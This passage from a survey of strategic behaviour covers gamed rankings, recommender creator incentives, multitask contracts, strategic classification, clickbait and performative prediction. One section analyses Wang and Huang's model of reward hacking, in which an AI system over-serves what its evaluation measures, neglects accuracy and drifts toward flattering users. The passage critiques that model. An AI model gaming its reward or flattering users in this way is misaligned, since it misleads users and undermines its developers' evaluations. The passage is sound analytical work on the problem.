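The behavior largely matched the theory. Winners tended not to change their documents. Raifer and colleagues also followed documents that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. The features of these documents moved toward the winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. This shows that copying came before success, but it doesn't show how common copying was among students who never reached first place.

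A separate test supports the same pattern. Raifer and colleagues trained a model to predict which previous loser would win the next round, using only how the documents had changed and how similar they were to the last winner. The model correctly labeled 87.8% of documents as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for labeling them all losers. The real ranking rule did not have a single peak, so the theory fits what the students could reasonably have believed about the ranker better than it fits the ranker itself. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) extends the theory to pages that target several queries.

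Human assessors judged fewer documents relevant as the competition went on, and ranking quality fell too. Raifer and colleagues see this as a harmful effect of search engine optimization, but the design of the competition probably contributed. From the second round, the ranker rewarded documents that differed from the original example, and students responded partly by adding irrelevant material. The instructions also said that documents did not have to be relevant.

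The size of the reward may also have mattered. Many students had stopped making significant changes by the middle of the competition, so from the fifth round the organizers gave more credit for high places and none for places below third. Keyword stuffing, which had mostly been declining, then increased.

### Rankings that reward variety

If every publisher copies the winner, searchers end up with several versions of the same page. A search engine can counter this by diversifying its results. In *Search results diversification in competitive search*, Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) found that diversification reduces copying among publishers who do not know the ranking rule.

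*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* studies competition among publishers who know the ranking rule completely. It compares two existing methods for diversifying results. A search for "iphone" might come from someone interested in prices or someone interested in colors. xQuAD gives a page credit for covering interests that the pages above it cover poorly, while xMMR gives it credit for being different from those pages.

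Although xQuAD is meant to diversify search results, it can lead publishers to make every page the same. Suppose half of searchers care about price and half about color. A page midway between the two is the most relevant on average. If the page ranked above is also midway, it covers both interests equally well, so the next publisher gains nothing by favoring one interest and also chooses the middle. When interests are uneven, there may be no equilibrium, as in an example with three publishers and interests split 75 to 25.

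With xMMR, a copy of a higher-ranked page earns nothing, so the pages differ in any equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists with two publishers, but there may be none with three, even when searchers' interests are evenly split.

One proposed ranking method fills each position with the page that would add the most value for searchers, using the same measure of value that determines publishers' payoffs. This always produces at least one equilibrium. If the measure rewards novelty, the pages in equilibrium are all different. In simulations with two to ten publishers, every run reached an equilibrium.

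These results assume that publishers can edit at no cost and that their interests match those of searchers. The ranker also breaks ties in a fixed order of publishers, and that order becomes the final ranking in the equilibrium that the authors construct.

### When creators specialize

Recommender systems serve people with different tastes, so a creator can aim for broad appeal or for one group. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) found that this choice depends on how often the system explores by showing items other than the best match. They represent users and items as vectors, and an item scores higher with a user the more closely their vectors align. A softmax function turns the scores into exposure, and its temperature controls the amount of exploration.

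Suppose two equally large groups of users have unrelated tastes. An item made for one group scores 1 with that group and 0 with the other, while an item halfway between scores 0.71 with both. If four creators all make the halfway item, each gets 25% of the exposure. At a temperature of 1, a creator who switches to serving one group drops to 22.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, the same switch raises the creator's share to 43%, because the system shows that group its best match most of the time.

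More exploration can therefore lead creators to make less varied content. Hron and colleagues found a similar link between exploration and diversity when they computed equilibria for recommenders trained on film and music data. This may be another drawback of smoothed rules, since a rule that discourages publishers from racing each other may also give them less reason to serve a minority.

The model assumes that creators know everything about the system and can place their items exactly where they want. Hron and colleagues consider this control perhaps their least realistic assumption, because creators usually don't know how changing a video will affect how the system represents it. Pure equilibria don't always exist in their model, with or without exploration.

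*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) lets creators choose the quality of their items, which Hron and colleagues hold fixed. Each user sees only the best match, and an item costs its arrow's length raised to a power β (unrelated to the β in softmax). If users fall into two groups with unrelated tastes, an item that scores q with one group costs q^β. An item that scores q with both groups needs an arrow √2 times as long, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much.

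Appealing to both groups doubles the audience, so it is worthwhile only if it less than doubles the cost, which requires β to be below 2. When β is above 2, creators specialize. The more similar the two groups' tastes are, the higher β must be for this to happen. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that specialization can let creators profit, because they compete less fiercely for the same users.

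## When does chasing the score also serve the goal?

Creators can usually raise their rank in several ways. The owner of a toaster-review site can test more toasters or write more alarming headlines. Both may bring clicks, but only testing helps readers. Whether competition for rank serves readers therefore depends on how creators divide their effort. Economists had already studied this kind of choice in employment contracts.

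### Effort moves toward what the designer measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested. In the model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and attending more to one makes it harder to attend to the others. A bonus for one task therefore draws attention away from the rest.

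Sometimes the best contract has no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure care, and a careless job is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care. Even a small bonus for punctuality would make the builder spend all of them on speed, so the homeowner does better with the flat fee.

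Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same model to AI systems. (Reward hacking is the usual name for gaming by an AI system that developers train against a reward.) Each quality of the system's output has a true weight w, which is how much the designer values it. A quality that the evaluation covers also has a reward weight r. The evaluation drives a share λ of the system's behavior, and the rest follows the designer's true weights, which the system has internalized. The system then acts as if its weights were

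λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers, and

(1 − λ)w for a quality that it leaves out.

Suppose a system that writes product summaries has 1 unit of effort to divide between readability and accuracy. The designer values both equally, so w is 1 for each, but the evaluation covers only readability, with r = 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so effort goes to each in proportion to the square of its weight.

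An even split of effort gives the designer a total value of 1.414. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy, so effort splits 0.8 to 0.2 and the total falls to 1.342. If λ is 0.9, accuracy gets only 1% of the effort and the total is about 1.09. Compared with the even split, λ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 37% but the total by only 5%, so a designer who looked only at the total could easily miss the change.

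Wang and Huang call the ratio of the system's weight to the true weight the distortion index. At λ = 0.5, it is 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy. They propose computing it before deployment by estimating the true weights w from surveys or experts and finding the system's weights r from the reward model's gradients. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index will predict flattery.

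The index is useful for ranking qualities by risk. Wang and Huang also state that a covered quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1, but the example contradicts this. The index for readability is exactly 1, yet readability gets 0.8 of the effort instead of 0.5. Even if r were 0.5, the index would be 0.75 and readability would still get 0.69. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others, because all the qualities compete for the same effort.

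Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, because each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds something to check. If every pair interacts, ten tools require 55 checks and twenty require 210. A testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will therefore cover a shrinking share of the checks. This count weights every interaction equally, so it doesn't measure how much value is at risk.

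### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang present reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that no training method can remove. Their proof is about falling short of the best possible result, and it relies on assumptions that often fail.

A single score can give weight to every quality that matters. For example, a system that maximized the sum of readability and accuracy would split its effort evenly between them and deliver the full 1.414. This contradicts the claim that an evaluation with fewer dimensions than the output must give some qualities no weight, with a single overall score as the extreme case. The harm in the example comes from leaving accuracy out of the score. Building a score that weighs everything correctly is hard in practice, but designers can reduce this measurement problem.

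The proof also assumes a fixed total amount of effort, so any effort added to readability must come from accuracy. Suppose instead that the system can use any amount of effort, with a penalty of 0.5 per unit and λ still at 0.5. Without a reward for readability, it puts 0.25 units into each quality, and the total value is 1. With r = 1, it puts 1 unit into readability and still puts 0.25 into accuracy, so the total value rises to 1.5. Accuracy gets less effort than the designer would like, but the reward doesn't reduce that effort.

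Effort on one quality may also help another. Suppose half of the effort on readability also counts toward accuracy, perhaps because rewriting a muddled sentence exposes mistakes. With 1 unit of effort, the designer would now put all of it into readability, for a total of 1.707, and the system does the same. Wang and Huang accept that such spillover reduces the distortion but hold that some remains unless the overlap is perfect, whereas in this example a half overlap removes it.

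Holmstrom and Milgrom let the worker choose the total effort, and their result allows for both possibilities. If the designer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5 instead, work on one task makes the other easier and the best bonus is 1.5. How strongly a designer should reward test scores therefore depends on whether drilling basic skills crowds out higher-level teaching or prepares students for it.

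### Rules that make honest effort pay

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) also gives the agent a fixed amount of effort, but lets one kind of effort improve several features at once. For example, a student can cheat on a test, copy homework answers or study. Each unit of effort adds 3 to the test score if spent cheating, 3 to the homework score if spent copying, or 2 to each score if spent studying.

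Studying is never the best way to raise either score alone. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, a unit of cheating is worth 2.4 and a unit of studying only 2, so the student cheats. If the test and homework count equally, cheating and copying are worth 1.5 each and studying is still worth 2. With these numbers, the student studies whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

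To test whether a designer can induce a kind of effort, Kleinberg and Raghavan ask how little other effort the agent could replace it with, without lowering any feature. Replacing one unit of studying takes two thirds of a unit each of cheating and copying, or 1.33 units in all, so the student saves nothing. If cheating and copying each added 5 points per unit, the replacement would take only 0.8 units. The student could then get the same scores with less effort, so no grading rule that rewards higher scores would make studying worthwhile.

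They proved that this test is exact. Whenever no replacement takes less effort, some weighted sum of the features induces the original effort, so the designer doesn't need a more complicated rule. Effort that affects no feature fails the test because the agent can drop it without changing any feature, which is why the summary-writing system neglects accuracy when only readability is scored.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also give the example of a review platform that ranks restaurants by their ratings and by how many people visit. A restaurant can pay for good reviews to raise the first measure or pay people to check in to raise the second, but better food raises both. A platform that weights the two measures in balance gives restaurants more reason to improve the food. However, it has to know roughly how much each kind of effort changes each measure, and those rates can shift. When AI makes fake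 reviews cheaper, the same weights may start to encourage restaurants to buy reviews instead of improving the food.

The choice of features matters as well as their weights. Rewarding causal features encourages improvement. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), it can also make a classifier more accurate, because agents who are willing to change enough move out of the range where the outcome is uncertain.

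If gaming and improvement raise the same single score and gaming takes less effort, no cut-off on one test can make improvement the better choice, but a series of tests can. Suppose faking a point takes 1 unit of effort and learning one takes 2, but a faked point lasts for one test while 80% of a learned skill carries over to the next. Holding a score of 10 by faking takes 10 units for every test. Holding it by learning takes 20 units for the first test and 4 for each later test, to replace the 2 points lost.

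*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models agents that can game or improve as they move up or down through levels with rising rewards. If each level is only a little harder than the last, an agent that never games can earn more in the long run than one that never improves. The steps have to be well chosen, because under some other sequences completely unqualified agents reach very high levels. Agents also have to look ahead, since one that considers only the current test will still choose whichever takes less effort, gaming or improving.

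### Classifying agents who can improve

The earlier training course needed a strict cut-off because coaching taught applicants nothing useful. Suppose preparation now teaches real skill and can raise each applicant's level by up to 0.2. Applicants' starting levels are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they still need a level of 0.5 to be qualified.

Any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7 now produces no errors. At 0.6, for instance, everyone who gets in has reached at least 0.6, and everyone who started out qualified can get there. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a designer therefore needs only an approximate idea of the true boundary to reach zero error. In ordinary machine learning, more data usually moves the error toward zero without eliminating it.

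Setting the cut-off too low is much more harmful. At 0.45, applicants who start between 0.25 and 0.45 study just enough to reach the cut-off, which leaves them unqualified. Including those who start between 0.45 and 0.5, the cut-off wrongly admits 25% of all applicants, compared with 5% if nobody could improve. Attias and colleagues conclude that cautious classifiers work better when agents can improve, and they found the same pattern in experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Models with a heavy penalty for false acceptances often made more errors at first, but these fell quickly as agents improved, sometimes to zero.

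Real improvement can also make learning harder. Attias and colleagues construct a case in which everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is qualified except at one exact point, and everyone outside that range can move anywhere. An ordinary learner could ignore a single point, but here all the outsiders might move to it if the rule accepts it. The training data will almost certainly not reveal where the point is, so no amount of data can bring the expected error below 25%. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, worked out exactly which families of rules avoid such problems. Apart from a technical limit on complexity, the main requirement is that any sample containing a rejected case must have a single most cautious rule that fits it.

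A cut-off can classify everyone correctly without serving the goal. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 both do so, but only the lower one produces more qualified people. With a cut-off of 0.5, applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5, who make up 20% of everyone, study and become qualified. With a cut-off of 0.7, those applicants can't get in, so they don't study, and the only people who do extra work are already qualified.

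In most real cases, preparation helps some people and not others. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that an agent who moves to a new score becomes as likely to succeed as people who had that score originally. They proved that, under this assumption and with a single feature, the most accurate cut-off is no lower than the one that ignores strategic behavior and no higher than the one that treats every change as gaming. The assumption fails for the books in the school admissions example, because buying books doesn't turn a family into one that reads. A designer who relied on the assumption in that case would set the cut-off too low.

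### Quality and clickbait

These results mostly concern one agent and one rule, but *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models competing creators who choose between gaming and improvement. A platform uses engagement, such as clicks or retweets, to choose one item to show each user. Quality and tricks such as sensational wording both raise engagement, but users dislike the tricks and leave if an item isn't worth their time.

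In the simplest version, an item with quality q and a level of tricks g has

engagement = q + g,

cost to the creator = q + γg,

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α.

The cost of a unit of tricks is γ, which is below 1, so tricks raise engagement at a lower cost than quality does. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the user's benefit from an item made with no effort. Among items that give the user a benefit of at least zero, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement, and its creator gets a prize of 1.

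Suppose all users are alike, with t = 1 and α = 0, so that they accept an item only if its tricks don't exceed its quality. Tricks take less effort than quality, so a creator uses as many as users will accept. To add more, the creator must also add quality. Every item in equilibrium therefore has equal amounts of both, and the items with the best content also have the most clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues proved that quality and tricks rise together whenever users are alike and tricks take some effort. If users differ in tolerance, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same group but not necessarily across all items.

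In this model, making tricks more expensive lowers quality. An item of quality q also needs q units of tricks, so it costs (1 + γ)q. No creator will spend more than the prize of 1, so the highest quality anyone offers is 1/(1 + γ). With two creators, each chooses quality at random between zero and that maximum, as in the earlier winner-takes-all contest, and the user sees the better item. Creators spend as much as before, but more of it goes on tricks.

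| Cost per unit of tricks (γ) | Average quality of the item shown |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Above 1 | 0.67 |

The last row lies outside the range that Immorlica and colleagues study. Once tricks take more effort than quality, creators stop using them and put all their effort into quality. A platform can therefore solve the problem by making tricks harder than honest work, but making them only somewhat harder can do damage.

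Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. Their inference depends on users recognizing and refusing bad items. If a creator can fool people into clicking with a headline, and the platform counts the click, the creator can use more tricks without adding quality.

### When random choice serves users better

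Higher quality doesn't necessarily leave users better off, because tricks can cancel its benefit. Suppose α is now 0.5, so users get some value even from a plain item, and γ is 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues' equilibrium formulas give these results for two creators and three ways of choosing an item.

| The platform picks | Average quality shown | Average benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most engaging item | 0.28 | 0.01 |
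| An item at random | 0 | 0.50 |
| The highest-quality item | 0.67 | 1.17 |

When the platform picks at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so both publish plain items and users get 0.5. When it picks by engagement, creators add tricks until users are almost indifferent between staying and leaving. Immorlica and colleagues proved that if users are alike and α is positive, random choice is always better for users than engagement ranking. When α is zero or negative, users get no net benefit under either rule.

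When users differ, ranking by engagement can do better or worse than choosing at random. Immorlica and colleagues found examples of both in a version of the model based on watch time, with two kinds of user. Engagement ranking did better when the two kinds had fairly similar tolerance for tricks, because creators then had reason to compete for both at once.

Immorlica and colleagues proved that ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality when users fall into many groups with very different tolerances. A creator can then realistically compete for only one group and has little reason to invest in quality for such a small audience. Platforms usually can't observe quality directly, so the researchers suggest asking a sample of users to rate it, even if the ratings are noisy.

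### A check on Twitter data

To test whether quality and tricks are correlated in practice, Immorlica and colleagues used an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Participants had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized feed, which Twitter ranks by engagement, and in their chronological feed. The researchers used how angry a tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a measure of tricks, and the number of favorites (the heart button) as a measure of quality. They calculated rank correlations, which are 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly.

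| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All the correlations are positive but weak, and all but the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently from one another, which would hide part of a real relationship. In the engagement-ranked feed, however, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for political or other tweets separately, so some of it must come from differences between the two kinds of tweet.

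A more serious difficulty is that favorites are a form of engagement. If anger itself makes people favorite tweets, the two measures will rise together even if angry tweets took no more care to write. Immorlica and colleagues also found positive correlations between favorites and many other emotions, including pleasant ones that wouldn't count as tricks in their model. That fits the simpler explanation that emotional tweets of any kind get more favorites. A stronger test would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how readers react, such as whether someone had checked the facts.

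## Does retraining the ranker on gamed data settle down?

When a designer retrains a ranker on items that creators changed to rank higher, creators adapt to the new version, which changes the data again. This loop can settle on a model that further retraining doesn't change, or it can continue forever.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory of this loop. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to return, which prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Gaming is also performative, because people change their features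 in response to the model that scores them.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a regression. Deploying the model brings about some distribution of data, D(θ). A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

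The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Because θ appears twice in the formula, a model can achieve low risk either by predicting its data well or by bringing about data that are easy to predict.

Repeated retraining works only on the predictions. In each round the designer treats the latest data as fixed and chooses

next θ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(current θ).

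If this step returns the current model, that model is performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which could stand for whether a borrower repays a loan. Some borrowers have a good record (X = 1) and others a bad one (X = −1). The model forecasts a repayment chance of ½ + θX, while the actual chance is

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the effect of the record itself and ε is the effect of the forecast. The forecast might have an effect because the bank offers better terms to people with high scores. Let both μ and ε be 0.2, and let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

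The forecast that best fits any batch of data is the repayment rate in that batch, so each retraining changes the forecast from θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, the forecast becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25.

| Model | θ | Forecast, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Actual repayment, bad record | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.2500 |
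| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 26% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, while the optimal model's are too extreme by 6.7 percentage points, which adds 0.0044 to its risk. But they also push the two groups further apart and make repayment easier to predict, which lowers its risk by 0.0086. The optimal model has lower risk overall because it makes outcomes more predictable, which need not be good for anyone. Here it does so partly by driving more people with bad records into default.

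### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters are a distance of 1 apart, the data they bring about differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
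- β is the smoothness of the loss. Moving a data point by 1, or the parameters by 1, changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves.

The proof compares two copies of the process that start from different models. If the models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, the two best fits can be at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the two copies closer. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. At 0.9, the same reduction takes 66.

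The condition is tight, since Perdomo and colleagues found cases at or above γ/β in which retraining never settles. If the loss has no curvature, even a tiny ε can keep retraining from settling. Suppose the loss is yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the data are always y = εθ. If θ starts at 1, y is slightly positive, so retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss is lowest. That makes y slightly negative, so the next round moves θ back to 1. Retraining keeps alternating between these two values however small ε is.

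The data can also change so abruptly that no finite ε can bound the change. Suppose a model forecasts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A traffic app would behave a little like this if every driver avoided a road whenever the app forecast a jam there. A forecast of 1 leads to an outcome of 0, so retraining gives a forecast of 0, which leads to an outcome of 1, and the forecasts alternate forever. No model is stable, and even the optimal forecast, ½, is wrong by ½ every time. Winner-takes-all rankings have similar jumps.

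Neural networks do not meet the curvature condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, recovered convergence by assuming that the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters. The loss then has to curve upward only in the predictions, as squared error does. Their result also assumes that deploying a model can change how common different kinds of data are but cannot create kinds that were impossible before. That would exclude a publisher who invents a new type of page to beat the ranker.

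### When the model's influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences its data. In his main example a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions, which raises their actual watch time. The average outcome for a video is

s + b × prediction,

where s is a stable signal, such as the video's quality, that does not depend on the model.

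If b is 3, each retraining triples the distance between the prediction and its stable value, so predictions grow without limit. The designer can prevent this by adding a penalty of δ × prediction² to the squared loss. The next prediction is then

(s + b × prediction) / (1 + δ),

which converges if b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. With b = 3 and δ = 6, every prediction tends to s/4. The predictions are far too low as estimates of watch time, but they still rank the videos by quality.

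The ranker can put videos in the wrong order if promotion helps some more than others. Suppose video A has quality 1 and gains nothing from promotion (b = 0), while video B has quality 0.8 and b = 1. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the worse video ranks first. With δ = 9, they settle at 0.1 for A and 0.089 for B, so A ranks first.

Gaming fits this model only in special cases. Hardt lets deployment change the mix of items in almost any way, but gaming also changes what an item's features indicate about its quality, as with the books in the school admissions example.

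### Retraining against people who game

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. D(θ), the data distribution that model θ produces, is the original population after each person has made a best response to the model, with true outcomes unchanged. The performatively optimal model is then the Stackelberg solution, which has the lowest loss once everyone has responded, but retraining can settle on a different model.

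The training course from earlier shows how. Applicants are qualified if their score before coaching is 0.5 or above, and coaching that teaches nothing can raise a score by up to 0.2. Suppose the course starts with a cut-off of 0.5 and later learns which applicants were qualified. Each year it considers cut-offs in steps of 0.01 and changes its own only if another would have separated qualified from unqualified applicants more accurately on the latest scores.

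In the first year, 20% of applicants pay to raise their scores to exactly 0.5, and all of them are unqualified. The course therefore raises its cut-off to 0.51. Applicants then bunch at 0.51, so the course raises it to 0.52, and this continues until the cut-off reaches 0.60. By then half the applicants bunched there are qualified, and rejecting them all would cause at least as many mistakes as it prevented. The cut-off stays at 0.60, and the course wrongly admits 10% of all applicants every year, whereas it would have made no mistakes if it had committed to 0.70.

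Perdomo and colleagues simulated a similar contest with real credit records from 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A bank repeatedly refitted a logistic regression to predict default. Borrowers could change three of the ten features: their use of existing credit, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans. If the model gave one of these features a weight of θ, every borrower shifted that feature by −εθ standard deviations, which didn't change their true chance of default. A higher ε made gaming easier.

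Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was below the theoretical limit γ/β, which was at most about 0.027 in this simulation. The theoretical limits can be stricter than necessary. A version that took one small step per round, instead of refitting fully, also converged for small values of ε, although none of them met the condition that guarantees convergence. Perdomo and colleagues also tracked the model's loss and accuracy from round to round with ε = 80, an extreme setting in which a weight of just 0.1 moves a feature by eight standard deviations.

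Retraining can settle down without restoring the information that gaming destroys. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same credit dataset to test prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. As simulated manipulation grew stronger, intervals based on the old, unmanipulated data fell well short of 90%. Retraining and recalibrating on fresh data kept them much closer to the target but made them considerably wider.

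### Seeking the optimum directly

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that a stable model and an optimal one can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by 1. If L is large, the bound guarantees little. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic constructed a case in which the stable model is the worst one available.

In a simple example, the loss is −θz + θ²/2 and the data are always z = εθ, so the performative risk is (½ − ε)θ². Both β and γ are 1, so the convergence condition holds when ε is 0.75. Each round of retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75, taking it from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and eventually towards 0. Each round also makes the model worse, because the risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and tends to 0, its highest possible value.

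A designer who wants the optimum has to account for how the data respond to the model. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex, and so has no misleading local minimum, if ε is at most γ/2β and the data satisfy a condition on how they respond to a blend of two models. The designer can then deploy slightly different models, measure the loss of each and move in the direction that lowers it. This requires no theory of how people respond, but it usually takes many deployments.

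Miller and colleagues also propose a faster method, in which the designer first estimates how the data respond to the model and then calculates the optimum. In the loan example, deploying θ = 0 and θ = 0.25 would produce repayment rates of 70% and 75% among people with good records. From these rates, the designer could calculate that ε is 0.2 and set θ to 0.333 without further retraining. Björkegren and colleagues did the same in Kenya, measuring people's responses before fitting their robust rule.

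Hardt found that, in his model, two ordinary retraining steps are also enough to calculate ε. In the loan example, θ rises by 0.2 in the first step and by 0.04 in the second, and ε is the second rise divided by the first. The calculation fails if the data are also changing for other reasons, such as a recession that affects repayment.

### Several learners at once

Designers often influence each other's data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes three such arrangements for banks. The banks may compete for the same customers, have separate customers who also watch what other banks do, or have isolated customers but want to use a common model.

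Competition can destabilize learners that would each settle down alone. Suppose several forecasters predict the same quantity, which equals 1 minus 0.3 times the sum of their forecasts, and each retrains to match the last outcome. If a single forecaster is 0.1 above the stable value, the outcome falls by 0.03, so the next forecast is 0.03 too low, and the errors shrink toward zero. If four forecasters are all 0.1 too high, the outcome falls by 0.12. Their next forecasts are 0.12 too low, the ones after that are 0.144 too high, and the errors keep growing.

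Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, generalize this with a matrix that records how strongly each learner's model can move every learner's best fit. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round as it passes between learners. For the forecasters, it is 0.3 with one, 0.9 with three and 1.2 with four. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed cases with a radius above 1 in which losses mount for a long time under any method that relies on each learner's own information.

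Whether retraining settles also depends on which learners influence which. If four learners form a ring and each influences only the next, with a strength of 0.9, the spectral radius is 0.9 and they settle. An earlier condition from *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) combines all the influences into one number and cannot guarantee convergence in this case. The paper also distinguishes stable equilibria from Nash equilibria, in which no learner could gain by considering how its own model changes the data. In a stable equilibrium, each model is the best fit to the data that result from all the models together, but a learner might still gain in this way.

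Smaller steps can prevent the swings. If each of the four forecasters moves only halfway to its new best fit, an error of 0.1 above the stable value becomes 0.01 below it, and the forecasts soon settle. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that learners that adjust the weights of a linear model in gradual steps converge if the steps are small enough. In their model, the result is both stable and optimal.

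Piliouras and Yu found that, for any fixed step size, there are settings in which learners with enough combined influence produce chaos. A single learner can do so alone if it has enough influence. In a chaotic system, two paths that start from nearly the same point can endlessly drift apart and come close together again. The paper's motivating example is a market in which hedge funds trade on their own price predictions. Each new fund adds influence, so a market that settles with a few funds may become unpredictable with many.

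Learners that do settle may reach different outcomes. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) models two identical mortgage banks. Each can accept low credit scores and charge a high interest rate, or require high scores and charge a low rate. Customers take the cheapest loan they can get, so each bank's data depend on both banks' rules. Over time, each bank shifts toward whichever option earns more against its rival's current behavior.

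This process reaches a Nash equilibrium from almost any starting point if the steps are small enough. Sometimes the banks end up alike, but they take opposite roles if a bank earns more from the riskier customers alone than from half of the safer ones, and more from all the safer customers than from half of everyone. Which bank takes which role then depends on where they started. An earlier version of the study, *Multi-Agent Performative Prediction Beyond the Insensitivity Assumption* (2025), explains that theorems that assume a small ε do not cover such markets because a slight price cut can win a firm every customer.

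### Stability and the goal

A stable model is the best fit to the data it causes, but it may not serve the goal. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor forecast, and the patient then dies. Retraining on that death confirms the forecast, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) found that when people's choices affect one another, searching for accurate, stable predictions can lead to the lowest possible social welfare, with high probability in their setting. An optimal model has the same limitation as a stable one, because the loss defines what counts as optimal. If a ranker's loss rewards it only for predicting clicks, it could be stable and optimal while every page it ranks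 is clickbait. The same caution applies to loops driven by users' own habits and to reward models that developers retrain on the outputs those models encouraged.

### Measured effects

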